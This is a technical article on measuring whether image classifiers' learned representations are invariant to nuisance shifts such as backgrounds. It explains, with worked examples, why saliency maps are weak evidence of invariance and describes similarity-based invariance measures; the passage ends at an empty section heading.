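# Testing Whether Learned Representations Are Invariant to Nuisance Shifts, and How Far Saliency Maps Can Be Trusted as a Check

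## What invariance, nuisance shifts and saliency maps are

In a neural network image classifier, most of the layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called the representation or embedding, and a last layer turns that list into a score for each possible label. The representation is invariant to a property of the picture if it stays the same when that property changes. The property might be the background, the lighting or the hospital that took a scan. "Stays the same" can mean several things, and it matters which one is meant.

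Researchers care about invariance because classifiers often fail on data from a new place. One common reason is that the network has come to depend on a property that correlated with the label only in the training data. Researchers can check for this dependence by comparing representations or accuracy before and after the property changes. They can also draw a saliency map, an image showing how important each pixel or region is to the model's output, and see whether the important regions are where a person would expect. The map is often the quicker check, but whether it is evidence of invariance depends on which kind of invariance is meant and on what the map computes.

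### A bird classifier

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to tell water birds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from land birds. In the training set, 95% of the water birds appear over water and 95% of the land birds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land.

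In Waterbirds, the background is a nuisance, meaning a property of the input that should not affect the answer. A rule that used only the background would still get 95% of the training pictures right. If the model uses the background in this way, the background is a shortcut, and the model's reliance on it is how much the output changes when the background changes and the bird does not. If the background matched the bird in every training picture, the training data could not show which of the two the task was about. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls such data a diagonal dataset. Waterbirds has about 240 mismatched training pictures, and only these show whether the label depends on the bird or the background.

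Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, to minimise average training error. It scored 97.3% on average in testing but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average weights each combination by its share of the skewed training set, so the rare ones hardly count. The network can still learn the rare combinations. A table in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% on the worst group and 93.5% on average for Group DRO, a training method that minimises the error of the worst group.

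### Two ways for a nuisance to shift

A domain is a group of data collected under one set of conditions. Suppose a nature reserve trains the bird classifier on pictures from its own cameras and then uses it elsewhere. The nuisance can change in how often it occurs or in how it correlates with the label, and these two changes have quite different consequences.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the largest group in Waterbirds at 3,498 pictures, which must be land birds on land. That leaves 1,241 pictures with water behind the bird, roughly 1,057 of them water birds. If the cameras moved to the shore, so that 80% of pictures had water in them, but the mix of birds over each background stayed the same, the background rule's accuracy would drop from 95% to about 88%. It would drop to 50% if each kind of bird turned up equally often over both backgrounds, and to 5% if the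 pairing reversed.

Yang and colleagues write the same distinction as a formula. They treat a picture x as made of core features c (the bird) and attributes a (the background), and split the probability of a label y into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The nuisance affects a label's probability through the middle factor. If a bird is so blurred that c carries no information, water behind it gives the label "water bird" a middle factor of 0.95/0.26, about 3.7, which raises its probability from 23% to 85%. Yang and colleagues call it a spurious correlation when this factor is far above 1 in training but not in testing, and attribute imbalance when one background is much rarer than another for the same kind of bird. Waterbirds has both, and also class imbalance, since land birds outnumber water birds about three to one.

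Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, draw the line elsewhere. With p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution of a nuisance z, they define

- diversity shift: D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two;
- correlation shift: D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over values that occur in both.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. Diversity shift counts only new values, so going from 26% to 80% water backgrounds adds nothing to it, whereas a test set with 30% of its birds on snow, which the training set never shows, scores 0.15. Going from the Waterbirds training set to one with balanced backgrounds gives a correlation shift of about 0.35, if the share of water birds stays the same. When Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities for existing benchmarks, most benchmarks had a lot of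 one and little of the other, and most of the special training methods they tried beat ordinary training on at most one kind of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate it with the difference between recognising a colleague in a party costume for the first time and recognising one who has put on another colleague's jacket.

### Four senses of invariance

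Write φ(x) for the representation of a picture x, and d and d′ for two domains. Four conditions go by the name of invariance.

- Pairwise: φ(x) = φ(x′), where x′ is a copy of x in which only the nuisance has changed.
- Marginal: p_d(φ(x)) = p_d′(φ(x)). The representations have the same distribution in every domain.
- Within-class: p_d(φ(x) | y) = p_d′(φ(x) | y) for every label y.
- Best-predictor: P_d(y | φ(x)) = P_d′(y | φ(x)), wherever both domains produce that value of φ(x). One last layer is then the best possible in every domain at once.

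Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the pairwise condition for the predictor f, the whole chain from picture to label, as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two settings z and z′ of the nuisance. If the representation meets the condition, every predictor built on it does too. A predictor can also meet the condition when its representation does not, because its last layer can give zero weight to the numbers that record the background. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) uses "domain-invariant" for the marginal condition. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, present the last three senses together, at first in a weaker form that requires only equal averages.

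The best-predictor condition comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which proposes training for it directly by finding a representation φ such that a single classifier w minimises the error R_d(w∘φ) in every training domain d. The paper's example is a cow classifier. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies across domains, so the representation should discard grass.

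The four senses come apart easily. Take two reserves, A and B, and suppose that a bird's shape settles its kind without error.

| What φ records | Reserves A and B | Pairwise | Marginal | Within-class | Best-predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | Water birds are 50% at A, 90% at B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shape only | Water birds are 50% at A, 90% at B | yes | no | yes | yes |
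| Background only | Half water birds at both; background matches bird in 90% of pictures at A, 80% at B | no | yes | no | no |
| Background only | Half water birds at both; background matches bird in 90% at both | no | yes | yes | yes |

The constant is invariant and useless, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, point out. Shape alone is presumably what everyone wants, and it fails the marginal test merely because B has more water birds. No cleverer representation would escape this. A short proof in *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) multiplies the marginal and best-predictor conditions together and sums over φ(x); what remains is p_d(y) = p_d′(y). So the two can hold together only if the classes are equally frequent in both domains. Forcing the marginal condition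 anyway does damage. A classifier that is perfect at A calls half its pictures water birds, must then call half of them water birds at B too, and can reach at most 60% there. (Arjovsky and colleagues give "at most 20%" for these frequencies, which looks like a slip.)

In the last row, a representation that encodes only the background passes every test that compares distributions, because the two reserves share the same bias. Such tests can detect a nuisance only if its behaviour differs between the available domains.

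Matching distributions can also go wrong more subtly. Zhao and colleagues take one domain spread evenly between −1 and 0 and another between 1 and 2, and move both onto the interval from 0 to 1. The distributions then coincide, but each point has opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier's error rates in them add up to 1. Before the move, a simple rule classified both domains without error.

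Requiring invariance within each class does not fully solve this problem, as Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020) show in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*. Suppose a stable trait c decides the label (positive if c ≥ 0), and the representation is c plus an offset that depends on the domain: 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second, and 0 in the test domain. Positive cases have c between 1 and 3 in the first domain and between 0 and 2 in the second, so their representations run from 2 to 4 in both. The negative cases line up in the same way. Within-class invariance therefore holds, and a cut at 1.5 classifies all training data correctly. In the test domain, the same cut correctly classifies 62.5% of all cases but only 25% of the positives. The pairwise condition fails, because the same object would score one unit higher in the second domain than in the first. Mahajan and colleagues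 therefore ask that the same object have the same representation in every domain. On an artificial dataset with a shortcut, training for this condition gave 77.8% accuracy in the new domain, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training and between 55.9% and 64.7% for three methods that match distributions within each class.

Some of these senses of invariance imply others. Shui and colleagues prove that within-class invariance implies marginal and best-predictor invariance if every class is equally frequent in every domain. Veitch and colleagues prove that the implications of pairwise invariance depend on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. In the bird example, the label causes the picture, so a pairwise-invariant predictor's output must be independent of the background within each class. When the input causes the label, as when the text of a product review earns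 it "helpful" votes, and a common cause links the nuisance to the label, the prediction must be independent of the nuisance overall. The two requirements generally conflict, so a tester who picks the wrong one may fail a good model. Even the right one is necessary but not sufficient for pairwise invariance.

Ordinary datasets contain no altered copies of the same input, so a lot of work compares distributions instead. Waterbirds is unusual because anyone can paste the same bird onto a second background and compare the representations φ(x) and φ(x′) directly, though measuring the difference takes some care.

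### How a saliency map comes about

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, give recipes for three common methods.

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. We run the picture through the network, pick one output, say the water-bird score Y, and work backwards through the layers to find ∂Y/∂xᵢ for each pixel i. This is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map is an image of the absolute values. Viviano and colleagues blur it a little because raw gradients are speckled.

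A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose the score rises one for one with a pixel's value up to 1 and is flat after that, and the pixel stands at 2. Its gradient is zero, although the pixel has added a full point to the score. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a reference picture r, usually all zeros, and averaging the gradient along the straight path from r to x:

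(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂Y(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. The pixel has moved by 2, so the product is 1, which equals the change in score. Over the whole picture, the values add up to the difference between the scores of x and r. However, the values depend on the choice of r. A pixel that equals the reference gets zero whatever its role, so with a black reference, a black cormorant almost disappears from the map.

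For occlusion, Viviano and colleagues divide the picture into a 15 × 15 grid, set one cell at a time to zero, and record how much the output changes, which requires no gradients. This comes closest to measuring reliance, but a picture with a black square is unlike anything in the training set. Also, if two cells carry the same information, blanking either one alone may not change the output.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps track of position. That layer consists of feature maps Aᵏ, each a coarse grid that responds to some visual pattern. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, set out the steps. Average the gradient of the class score over all Z positions of each feature map, which gives that map a weight,

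wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂Y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

then add up the feature maps with these weights, Lᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ, and enlarge the result to the size of the picture. The usual version also sets negative values to zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate a weakness with three feature maps of 80 positions, in which parts of an object switch on 15, 4 and 2 positions, each with a gradient of 1. The weights come out as 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Every active position matters equally to the score, yet the smallest part appears at about an eighth of the brightness of the largest. Their own variant, Grad-CAM++, rescales the weights to even this out. With plain Grad-CAM, a small but decisive mark in a picture could come out faint by the same arithmetic.

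In their usual form all four methods explain a class score, not the representation. For the input gradient, if the last layer is a weighted sum of the numbers φⱼ, the chain rule gives

∂Y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ ∂φⱼ/∂xᵢ

The map is a weighted sum of how each number in the representation responds to the pixel. If wⱼ is zero, φⱼ can depend strongly on the background without affecting the map. Terms of opposite sign can also cancel. Replacing the last layer with one for a different task changes the map, even though the representation stays the same. So a map concentrated on the bird is at most evidence about the predictor, and it does not establish that even the predictor is invariant.

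### Scoring a map

Researchers go beyond visual impressions by comparing the map with a mask, which is a region, usually drawn by a person, that contains the object or the relevant evidence. In the small map below, the scores add up to 100 and the mask is the central block of four cells.

```
 2    3    2    1
 4   30   12    2
 3   14    5    2
 9    8    2    1
```

Energy in box is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask. Here the cells in the mask sum to 30 + 12 + 14 + 5 = 61 out of 100, so the energy in box is 0.61. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring cell and counts a hit if that cell is in the mask. The 30 is in the mask, so this map is a hit. A dataset's score is its proportion of hits. Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so the saliency map must first be converted to a region. Viviano and colleagues do this by keeping as many of the top-scoring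 pixels as the mask contains. The top four cells here are 30, 14, 12 and 9. Three of them are inside the mask, and the two regions together cover five cells, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6.

These measures can disagree. Swapping the 30 and the 9 moves the peak to the bottom left corner. The top four cells stay the same, so the IoU is still 0.6, but energy in box falls to 0.40 and the pointing game result is a miss.

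None of the numbers means much without its chance level. For a map with equal scores everywhere, energy in box equals the fraction p of the picture that the mask covers, and a random point hits the mask with the same probability p. For IoU, take two independent random regions that each cover a fraction p. They share p² of the picture on average and together cover p + p − p², so the ratio is about

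p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The formula gives 0.33 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.2. It is approximate, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. On the small grid, with p = 0.25, it gives 0.14, while the exact average is 0.16. Real maps and masks are also unlikely to be independent. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map that favoured the middle of every picture would score higher than the formula predicts, even if it did not depend on where the bird was.

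AUC is a similar measure of how well a classifier performs under shift. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If three water birds score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two land birds score 0.5 and 0.2, the water bird scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the ranking is consistently backwards, as it would be for a classifier that used only the background once the pairing of birds and backgrounds reversed. AUC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, so changing only the share of water birds does not affect it.

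Researchers use saliency maps in three comparisons, and a match in any of them counts as visual agreement. They compare a map with a mask to see whether the score depends on the right region. They compare one model's maps of a picture before and after the nuisance changes. They also compare two models' maps of the same picture, for instance one model trained on data with a shortcut and one trained on data without it. IoU works for all three comparisons, while energy in box and the pointing game need a marked region. The chance formula, p/(2 − p), suits the first comparison best. Maps of nearly the same picture, or from two networks of the same design, can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the nuisance, so the formula probably gives too low a threshold for the other two comparisons.

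## A two-pixel example of why a matching map does not prove invariance

Consider a picture with only two pixels, one showing the object and one showing the background. The class s is +1 or −1, each half the time. The brightness b of the scene is a nuisance that adds the same amount to both pixels:

- object pixel: x₁ = s + b
- background pixel: x₂ = b

The representation is a single number, and the classifier answers +1 when that number is above zero. Here are three ways to calculate it.

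| Representation | Value | Gradient (object, background) | Share of gradient on object | Accuracy at b = 0 | Accuracy at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object minus background | s | (1, −1) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Object only | s + b | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Object plus background | s + 2b | (1, 1) | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The representation "object minus background" is invariant to brightness in the pairwise sense because the brightness cancels. Yet half of its gradient lies on the background, so its energy in box is 0.5. This is exactly the chance level, because a mask around the object covers half of this picture.

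"Object only" has a perfect energy in box of 1, but its value changes with brightness, and it is not invariant in any of the four senses. When b goes from 0 to 2, the value for the negative class rises from −1 to 1, and the classifier gets every s = −1 case wrong. No other cut-off would work at both brightness levels, because a value of 1 corresponds to the positive class in dim pictures and the negative class in bright ones.

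Comparing maps from before and after the shift does not expose the problem. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, whatever the input (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*). Each representation in the table therefore has the same gradient map at b = 0 and at b = 2. "Object only" passes both the comparison with the mask and the comparison across conditions.

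A gradient map treats pixels one at a time, but a change in brightness moves both together. Its effect on a representation is the sum of the signed gradients, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for the first representation, 1 for the second and 2 for the third. More generally, a linear representation w·x is invariant to a nuisance that moves the pixels in direction v if w·v = 0. The usual map drops the signs, so "object minus background" and "object plus background" have identical maps, even though a change in brightness cancels out in the difference and doubles in the sum.

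Integrated gradients does worse here. With a black reference image, it multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, so the map for "object minus background" is (s + b, −b). At b = 0, the whole map is on the object. At b = 2, the background's share is two fifths for the positive class and two thirds for the negative class. The map of the invariant representation therefore changes considerably with brightness, while the map of "object only" stays entirely on the object. Occlusion with zeros gives scores of the same size.

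### Suppressors

The background pixel in "object minus background" is a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the label but helps cancel noise in another feature. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) gave essentially the same example for brain recordings. One channel picks up the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another picks up the heartbeat alone. The best linear classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so their weights are equal in size. They warn that a surgeon who read such weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

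In their next, more extreme example, the first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has 0.04, which is noise around zero. The best linear combination has a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, so two thirds of the gradient lies on a channel with no information about the class.

Wilming and colleagues derive the general rule for two features, of which only the first depends on the class. If the noise in them has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c, the best weights satisfy

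w₂ / w₁ = −c σ₁ / σ₂

In the two-pixel picture c = 1 and σ₁ = σ₂, so the ratio is −1. If the background pixel registered the brightness at half strength, the best classifier would have to double it before subtracting, and the object's share of the gradient would fall to a third. The model would be just as invariant as before. The background's share of the map therefore depends on how strongly the background registers the noise, which is irrelevant to checking for shortcuts.

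Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest that lighting and weather can act as suppressors in photographs. They also discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute as a shortcut, or it may be using it to remove the trace of sex from the other inputs, which would make the output invariant to sex. In the second case, a reviewer who rejected the model for that weight would be objecting to the step that makes it invariant. An importance score alone does not distinguish the two cases. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, compare them experimentally with watermarked pictures of cats and dogs.

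The same problem occurs in non-linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), in which d cancels. Its gradients with respect to x₁, x₂ and the suppressor x₃ are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. When s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, x₃ has half of the total absolute gradient.

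Haufe and Meinecke's paper proposed the Pattern method, which corrects this problem, at least for linear models. It replaces each weight with the covariance between that pixel and the model's output over a dataset. If the brightness has a variance of 1, "object minus background" gets the map (1, 0), entirely on the object, and "object only" gets (2, 1), with a third on the background. This puts the two in the right order. The method works only if the brightness varies in the dataset. If b were 0 throughout, both maps would be (1, 0). Gjølbye and colleagues extend the method to non-linear models by fitting it to the data around each input. Their version gave fewer false positives than standard methods on artificial images with known answers, but it needs representative training data, which an outside reviewer may not have.

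### A nuisance that lies on the object

Now suppose the objects are red or green on a black background. The color matches the label in 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of later ones. A classifier sums red minus green over the whole picture and predicts the label from the sign of the total. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

Its integrated-gradients map, again with a black reference, has a score of magnitude 1 on every object pixel and 0 everywhere else. Energy in box and IoU are therefore both 1, in the training pictures and in the later ones. Unlike the gradient map of "object minus background", this map correctly shows which pixels affect the answer, but it doesn't show which property of those pixels affects it.

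Trained networks behave much like this. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour agreed with the label in 80% of pictures in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in testing. The digit's shape agreed with the label in 75% of pictures in every domain. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in testing, while a network given the same digits in grey scored 73.0% in testing. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In the pictures, both bits are in the same pixels, so no map of locations could separate them.

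Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, did look at the maps. They trained a network on a version with a separate colour for each of the ten digits. It scored 100% in training and 23% in testing, where the colours no longer matched the digits. In one example they show, a zero has the colour of the training nines. The network classified it as a nine, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the digit.

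Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, put two different last layers on one frozen network, one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. In their two demonstration pictures, a blue cube and a red ball, the Grad-CAM maps for shape and colour were nearly identical. Two pictures are a small sample, but we would expect this result if both properties are in the same place. Properties spread over the whole picture raise the same difficulty. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists background texture and colour cast as concepts whose importance is hard to judge from a heatmap because they overlap.

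### Four premises

To get from "the maps fall on the object" to "the representation is invariant to the nuisance", one needs something like these premises:

1. The map shows what the model uses.
2. The region identifies the feature.
3. The inspected images cover the shift.
4. A map of the output speaks for the representation.

**The map shows what the model uses.** "Object minus background" breaks this premise if using a pixel means that its content affects the answer, because half of the gradient is on a pixel whose brightness never reaches the output. This error makes a good model look bad. The opposite error is a map that highlights the right region when the model barely depends on it. Han and Kim (2026) found this error in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, which studied two networks that use heart ultrasound to estimate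 how much blood the heart pumps out per beat. The maps overlapped the left ventricle, the chamber that matters, 3.55 and 4.20 times as much as random maps did. Han and Kim then filled the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. This moved one network's estimate only twice as much as filling a control region of equal area, and the other's six times as much. For the network that depended less on the ventricle, neither the ventricle nor the region that the map picked out made a difference in 62% of cases, yet the overlap in those cases was still 3.39 times chance.

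A defender can therefore add a replacement test with a control region, but such a test still fails on suppressors. Blacking out the background pixel at b = 2 changes the output of "object minus background" from −1 to 1 for the negative class, so the test would count the background as important. To test invariance to brightness, the tester has to change the brightness of both pixels together.

**The region identifies the feature.** The tint classifier violates this premise, and so does "object only", whose single pixel contains both the class and the brightness. The defender can try to show that the nuisance leaves no trace inside the region. This is plausible for a hospital's printed tag in the corner of an X-ray, but less plausible for the scanner's contrast settings, which affect every pixel. Otherwise, the defender can recolour the object without changing its shape and check whether the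 output changes.

**The inspected images cover the shift.** "Object plus background" breaks this premise when the maps come from integrated gradients with a black reference. In pictures with b = 0, the background pixel equals the reference and scores zero, so the map lies wholly on the object, even though the model fails at b = 2. Brighter pictures would be enough to reveal this, because at b = 2 two fifths or two thirds of the map moves to the background, depending on the class. More pictures would not help for "object only" and the tint classifier, since their maps stay on the object in all conditions. If the new pictures have labels, though, the drop in accuracy is visible without a map.

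Whether a map of the output is evidence about the representation can depend on where one draws the line between the representation and the last layer. Suppose the representation is the pair (x₁, x₂) and the last layer does the subtraction. Every map of the output is the same as for "object minus background", but both numbers in the representation now rise by 2 when b goes from 0 to 2. Someone defending the invariance claim can compare φ(x) with φ(x′), or claim only that the predictor is invariant, which is often enough if nobody plans to reuse the representation.

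Most of these repairs involve changing the nuisance and measuring the effect, and someone who can do that hardly needs the map to establish invariance. The map may still help identify which nuisance to change.

### How much a match is worth

The premises need not hold perfectly for a match to be evidence. What matters is whether a match is likelier when the model is invariant than when it is not. Write M for a match and I for invariance. By Bayes' rule,

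P(I | M) / P(not I | M) = [P(I) / P(not I)] × [P(M | I) / P(M | not I)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, and some hypothetical numbers show its effect. Suppose that half of all models are invariant, and that the maps match for 80% of the invariant models and 70% of the others. Among 200 models, 80 invariant ones and 70 others match, so a match raises the probability of invariance from 0.50 only to 80/150, or 0.53. If only 20% of the other models matched, a match would raise it to 80/100, or 0.80. The two cases differ only in how often non-invariant models produce a match, and we can't learn that rate by looking at one model, however impressive its map looks.

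Looking at more pictures does not make up for a weak likelihood ratio here. With a ratio of 0.8/0.7, eleven matches would take the probability past 0.80 if they were independent, but matches from the same model are not independent in the sense this calculation requires. The tint classifier's map covers the object in every picture, so matches after the first add no evidence.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the nuisance. For tint it is about 1, because a model that uses shape and a model that uses tint would both produce a map on the object. For a tag in the corner it could be much higher, if the map would highlight the tag when the model used it. The ratio can also be below 1. If the only candidates were "object minus background" and "object only", a gradient map that lay wholly on the object would prove that the model was *not* invariant.

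Han and Kim provide a rare measurement of something close to this ratio, though for dependence on the ventricle rather than for invariance. They tested how well a map's overlap separates cases in which the network depends on the ventricle from cases in which it does not. The AUC was 0.515 for the less dependent network and 0.666 for the other. At 0.515, high overlap is almost as common in one group as in the other, so it provides almost no evidence about a particular case.

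Training a network to produce good maps probably weakens the evidence further, since it can make matches more common whether or not the model is invariant. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested a method that rewards a brain-tumour classifier when the map of a flipped or cropped scan matches the flipped or cropped map of the original. The share of maps peaking inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, and energy in box rose from 11% to 18%. Three tests of how well the maps reflected the model, which remove or restore pixels in order of importance, gave mixed results. One improved (0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57. Akter and colleagues point out that a map can be perfectly consistent under flips and crops while highlighting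 a shortcut. This is a real risk in their dataset, because earlier work had shown that the tumour type can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour.

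## Comparing representations of an image before and after a change

The most direct test of pairwise invariance needs no saliency map. The tester alters a picture in a known way, runs the original and the copy through the network, and compares the two representations. In a trained network they will almost never be exactly equal, so the tester needs some way to judge whether a difference is large. Most studies start from cosine similarity,

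cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For rotation, the test goes as follows.

1. Collect pictures x₁, …, xₙ of different objects, preferably of the kind the model will meet in use.
2. Make a copy x′ᵢ of each picture, rotated by, say, 30°.
3. Run all the pictures through the network and record the representation at one chosen layer.
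4. Average cos(φ(xᵢ), φ(x′ᵢ)), the similarity between each picture and its own rotated copy. Call this average I.
5. Average cos(φ(xᵢ), φ(x′ⱼ)) for i ≠ j, the similarity between each picture and the rotated copies of other objects. Call this average U.
6. Compare I with U, then repeat for other angles.

### Why the test needs unrelated pictures

Suppose that I is 0.95. This looks like near-perfect invariance to rotation, but if U is 0.93, it means little. Replacing the object altogether lowers the similarity by 0.07, and merely rotating it lowers the similarity by 0.05, which is five sevenths as much. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, put the comparison into one number:

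adjusted invariance = (I − U) / (1 − U)

A value of 1 means that rotation changes nothing, and 0 means that a rotated copy is no closer to its original than a different object is. Here the result is 0.02/0.07, or 0.29. A second network with I = 0.80 and U = 0.20 would get 0.75, even though its raw similarity is lower.

U can be high just because all the representations share a large component. Suppose each representation is the sum of a shared vector of length m and an individual part of length 1. The individual parts are at right angles to the shared vector and, for different objects, to each other. Then U = m²/(m² + 1), which is 0.93 when m is about 3.6. If an object's individual parts before and after rotation have a similarity of c, then I = (m² + c)/(m² + 1), and the adjusted score equals c. In the example, the part that distinguishes one object from another has a similarity of only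 0.29 after rotation, and the shared part contributes 0.93 of the 0.95.

In the extreme case, called collapse, the network maps every picture to the same point. This is the constant representation from the bird example, which is invariant but useless. I and U are then both 1, so the adjusted score is 0/0, which is undefined. Biscione and Bowers found something close to collapse in an untrained, randomly initialized VGG11, a standard image network. Its representations hardly changed when the object was rotated, or even when it was replaced with a different object.

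A model trained only to give a picture and its altered copy similar representations could succeed by giving every picture the same representation. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text, toward this goal in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, they therefore added a second term, with weight λ, that keeps the representation of each unaltered picture close to what it was before. Fine-tuning made the representations of pictures and their copies more similar with both λ = 0 and λ = 1. The model got worse at its task with λ = 0, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures barely changed with λ = 1.

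The baseline in step 5 uses rotated copies of the other objects because a baseline from unaltered pictures can make a network look more invariant than it is. Some of the networks that Biscione and Bowers trained only on unaltered objects gave clearly different representations to different objects when they were unaltered, but similar ones once they were altered. For these networks, a baseline from unaltered pictures would have been too low.

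### Measuring one unit at a time

The idea of dividing by a baseline goes back at least to Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, who applied it to single units. A unit is one number in the representation, and it fires when that number exceeds a threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues set each threshold so that the unit fires on about 1% of random pictures. They then took the set Z of pictures that excite the unit most, made a set T(z) of slightly altered versions of each, and counted how often the unit still fired:

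L(i) = (1/|Z|) Σ_{z∈Z} (1/|T(z)|) Σ_{x∈T(z)} fᵢ(x)

S(i) = L(i) / G(i)

Here fᵢ(x) is 1 if unit i fires on x and 0 otherwise, and G(i) is its firing rate on random pictures. If G(i) is 0.01, the score S(i) can reach 100. A unit that fired on everything would have L(i) = G(i) = 1 and score only 1. A network's score is the average over its highest-scoring units, because a good network might use some units to represent what an object is and others to represent how it is turned.

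Some of the altered pictures were synthetic stripe patterns, and others were neighbouring video frames, up to five frames away at 60 frames per second, so the researchers could test real rotation in depth without simulating it. In a convolutional deep belief network, an early design with built-in tolerance to small shifts, the second layer scored higher than the first on every test. The score rose from 68.7 to 95.3 for shifted stripes and from 10.7 to 19.3 for rotation in depth. A score of 19.3 still means that the units stopped firing in about four fifths of the frames within a twelfth of a second. Adding layers helped much less in plain stacked autoencoders, which lack this tolerance.

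Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, dropped the threshold and used variances. For a unit a, they build a table with a row for each of n pictures xᵢ and a column for each of m alterations tⱼ, and compute

NV(a) = [ (1/n) Σᵢ Varⱼ a(tⱼ(xᵢ)) ] / [ (1/m) Σⱼ Varᵢ a(tⱼ(xᵢ)) ]

NV divides the average variance within a row, where only the alteration changes, by the average variance within a column, where only the picture changes. If three pictures in three rotations give the rows (1, 2, 3), (5, 6, 7) and (9, 10, 11), each row has a variance of 1 and each column a variance of 16, so NV is about 0.06. An NV of 0 means exact invariance, and an NV of 1 means the alteration affects the value as much as the choice of picture does. A dead unit, whose value never changes, would give 0/0, so Quiroga and colleagues assign it an NV of 1 to ensure it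 is not counted as invariant.

Quiroga and colleagues checked NV on small networks by training them on increasingly altered pictures, which should make them more invariant. NV fell as expected, while the 2009 firing score often moved in the wrong direction. The comparison may be unfair to the older score because they approximated its thresholds with a normal distribution. The formula they print would also make units fire on 99% of pictures rather than 1%, though this may be a misprint.

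### Measuring the whole representation

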